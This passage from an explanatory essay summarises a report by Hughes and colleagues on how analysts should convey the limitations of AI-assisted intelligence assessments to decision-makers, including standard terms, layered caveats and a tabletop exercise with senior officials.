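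UK analysts already use one scale for probability and another for confidence in their analysis. Hughes and colleagues recommend adding standard terms for limitations caused by using AI, along with guidance on when a report needs to mention AI. Standard terms would help only if decision-makers learned what they mean, since readers interpret probability words very differently. Hughes and colleagues therefore also recommend training for decision-makers and short optional briefings before high-stakes meetings.

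The report proposes presenting technical caveats in layers so that they don't bury the main judgement. Readers without technical knowledge should be able to understand the assessment, and details of the system's performance and limitations should be available on request. The ministry's brief could likewise say "Waiving fees may increase cataract surgery (low-certainty evidence)" and link to a note giving the number of studies, their weaknesses and the checker's result. The hedge and the grade need to stay in the sentence because the minister may not open the note.

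These recommendations come from interviews and focus groups with 30 people and an exercise with 16 senior officials. In the exercise, the officials discussed invented outputs from a machine-learning system in a scenario about election security. They were generally more confident in AI's ability to identify events than to explain their causes, and more willing to trust its findings when non-AI sources agreed. The exercise shows what experienced decision-makers say they want, but it did not measure whether layered presentation or standard terms improved their decisions. The officials also knew researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

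According to the report, the organisation producing an assessment must evaluate the accuracy and error rates of its AI methods, and its analysts must account for the limitations in their conclusions. A hedge doesn't pass that duty to the minister who reads it. But Hughes and colleagues warn that checking AI outputs by hand can cancel out the time saved. An organisation that accepts this responsibility therefore needs its added layer to flag few enough claims for its analysts to check them properly.
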